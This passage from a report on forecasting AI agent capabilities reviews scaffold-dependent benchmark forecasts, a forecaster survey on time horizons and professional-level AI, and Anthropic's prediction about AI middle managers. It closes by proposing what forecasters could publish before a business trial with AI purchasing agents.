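The extra step improved predictions that started from the release date, but going from training compute to the Arena rating gave the worst predictions. The researchers chose the second-best version, from release date to Arena rating, because almost every public model has a rating. Some of the periods they predicted were only two months long, so the check is weak evidence about the forecasts they made in February 2025, which looked almost a year ahead.

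Their forecasts for January 2026 covered three tests of agents:

| Test | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is expert level) | 0.73 | – |

On SWE-Bench Verified, the forecast for the best scaffold was fairly good. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the prediction. The forecast for a simple scaffold was much too low. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, where models run with a minimal scaffold, the same model scored about 74%, 20 points above the prediction.

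Pimpale and colleagues had expected a good scaffold to add 33 points, but it added only six or seven. Their expectation was reasonable in early 2025, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their scaffold and 62% with the best public one. Newer models seem to need much less help from the software around them. Part of the 20 points may come from looser limits, since Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold stopped after 50 messages. They had also warned that their forecasts might be too low, because the forecasts didn't account for new models trained to reason at length before answering.

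The forecast dates also depended heavily on the scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified around March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with a simple one. For expert level on RE-Bench, they gave December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. They had so few models that such a wide range is justified, but it's of little use for planning.

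Nobody has published a forecast of this kind for running a business, and general ability may be a poor guide to it. Claude Fable 5.2 was among the strongest public models in November 2026 but came 12th on Vending-Bench 2. Hong reports that the six models that failed Epoch AI's standard for an employee included the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of ability. Models could be getting steadily closer to that standard while the number that pass stays at zero, so Epoch AI would need to publish how far each model fell short for the results to be useful in forecasting.

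### Asking forecasters

People can account for things that a trend line leaves out, such as a shortage of training data or a new law. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record).

In one question of the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress the panel expected by the end of the year had happened before the survey closed.

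Extending a simple trend line would have implied faster progress than the panel expected. METR had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 131 days. Starting from 1.5 hours, that pace gives 5.8 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by March 2027. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The Mythos result supports the trend line, though the panel could still be right that progress will slow before models reach eight hours.

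The panel also forecast when AI would outperform top professionals. The institute defines this as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

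On these figures, the overall chance of such a system by 2050 is 40%, which is the 80% chance that it happens at all times the 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does. The overall chance passes 50% at around 2057, though this is a rough estimate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

The date is also a poor guide to when agents could run a purchasing department. The definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including accounting and tax law, so the date depends on whichever one AI takes longest to master, and agents could be good buyers decades earlier.

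Forecasters can also say in advance what they would conclude from a result. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to happen given several hypothetical results on tests of AI research ability. METR says there is still significant disagreement about what such measurements imply.

A business trial could use the same approach. Before running a café trial for a year, the organisers could ask forecasters how likely agents are to run purchasing departments by 2030 if the café makes a profit, and how likely if it doesn't. If the answers are 60% and 20%, the trial is well worth running. If they are 42% and 38%, the forecasters expect to learn little about purchasing departments from the café, and the money might be better spent on another test.

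### What became of the AI middle managers?

In June 2025, after its office shop had lost money, Anthropic predicted that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". It gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the prediction as a whole. But its reasoning included several claims that we can compare with the evidence of late 2026:

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better tools and prompts would fix many of the failures | The shop was mostly profitable by late 2025, after the tools, prompts and model had all changed |
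| Better models would fix others | The best Vending-Bench 2 score tripled in a year, and breakdowns became rare |
| People might soon take instructions from an AI about what to order and stock | Agents have managed staff at a café and a shop since April 2026 |

The first two claims have held up well, though the office shop can't show how much each change contributed. The third came true quickly, at least in experiments.

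Anthropic also said that, to be adopted, AI would have to be competitive with people at a lower cost. It didn't predict when AI would meet this condition, though the condition is what matters most to a firm choosing between hiring a person and paying for an agent. The available evidence is discouraging but indirect. The San Francisco shop and all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench lost money, but these were new ventures, and a middle manager usually joins a firm that already has customers. None of these trials put an agent into an established business and compared it with the manager it replaced.

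Anthropic's prediction applied only "in some cases", and one firm saving money on one manager might satisfy that. It also left open whether AI managers would replace existing jobs or lead to new kinds of business. The prediction was therefore very hard to get wrong. If Anthropic had given a 50% chance that, by the end of 2026, an agent would manage a team for six months at a lower cost than a person, we could at least say that no published trial has shown this.

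### Will progress on checkable tasks carry over?

Forecasters who agree about past scores can still disagree about what happens next. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. They say many heads of AI companies instead hold a view they call "technological determinism", that superintelligence will sweep away such obstacles. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

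A similar delay is likely in purchasing. Even if an agent could do all of a buyer's work tomorrow, a firm would still have to change its approval rules, connect its accounting software and decide who is responsible for a bad order. Such delays are a strong reason not to treat a capability forecast as an adoption forecast, but they are little evidence of whether the agent could do the work. A forecaster should therefore give separate dates for when agents will be able to run a department and when a given share of firms will let them.

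Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This gap matters more for forecasts from trials because most trend lines come from tasks that a program can score. In their test of open-ended work, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the AI research papers that frontier agents wrote.

That result shows a gap, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing. Other evidence is mixed. Naam's comparison suggests that AI is improving more slowly on real work inside OpenAI than on METR's tasks. But METR found that models went from clearly inadequate to borderline at designing AI evaluations within a year, so AI is improving at open-ended work too.

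Mertens and colleagues found that models improved across thousands of different office tasks at once, which is some reason to expect the gains to carry over. Skills such as planning, searching and noticing mistakes may also be useful in both kinds of work. However, the office tasks were all text-based, so they are weak evidence about managing a team or rescuing a failing shop.

The two sides make different predictions about how far AI performance on open-ended work will lag behind performance on checkable work. If gains carry over, the lag should stay fairly constant, and a forecaster can shift the trend line for checkable work by that many months. If the gap is growing, the lag will get longer with each generation of models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models and scaffolds, which should help show whether the lag is growing.

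### What to publish before a trial starts

A forecaster who chooses the line, the scaffold and the standard of success after seeing the results can make almost any prediction look right. The remedy is to publish these choices first. For a claim about purchasing, a forecast might look like this:

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| **Target** | An agent does all the purchasing for 20 cafés for six months. A café counts as a success if its total cost is no higher than in the comparison group and its menu is no more often incomplete |
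| **Scaffold** | Software that any café could buy on the first day, with no changes during the trial |
| **Human help** | At most one hour per café per week, with every intervention logged and its cost included |
| **Comparison group** | 20 similar cafés with human buyers, with a coin toss deciding which café in each pair gets the agent |
| **Range** | 11 successes as the best estimate, with an 80% chance of between 4 and 17 |
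| **Date** | The trial ends by 31 December 2028 |

The total cost has to include model fees, wasted food and the time people spend correcting the agent. Otherwise, an agent could appear cheap because people were doing part of its job. Freezing the scaffold prevents engineers from repairing failures during the trial, so the results show what the original system could do. Engineers could still test an improved version in a second trial.

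The range matters as much as the best estimate. If only three cafés succeed, the forecaster was wrong by a standard set beforehand and can't dismiss the result as bad luck. A single forecast can still be right or wrong by luck, so forecasters need to publish many. About eight in ten results should fall inside their 80% ranges, and if only five in ten do, the ranges are too narrow.

Forecasters should also publish what a simple rule predicts, so readers can see whether the forecasters' judgement improves on it. For example, one rule is to extend the trend in Vending-Bench 2 scores from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon. This predicts a best score in November 2027 of about $27,700 if scores keep rising at the same dollar rate, or about $50,800 if they keep rising at the same percentage rate. An expert whose forecasts are regularly less accurate than the dollar-rate rule would do better to use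 the rule.
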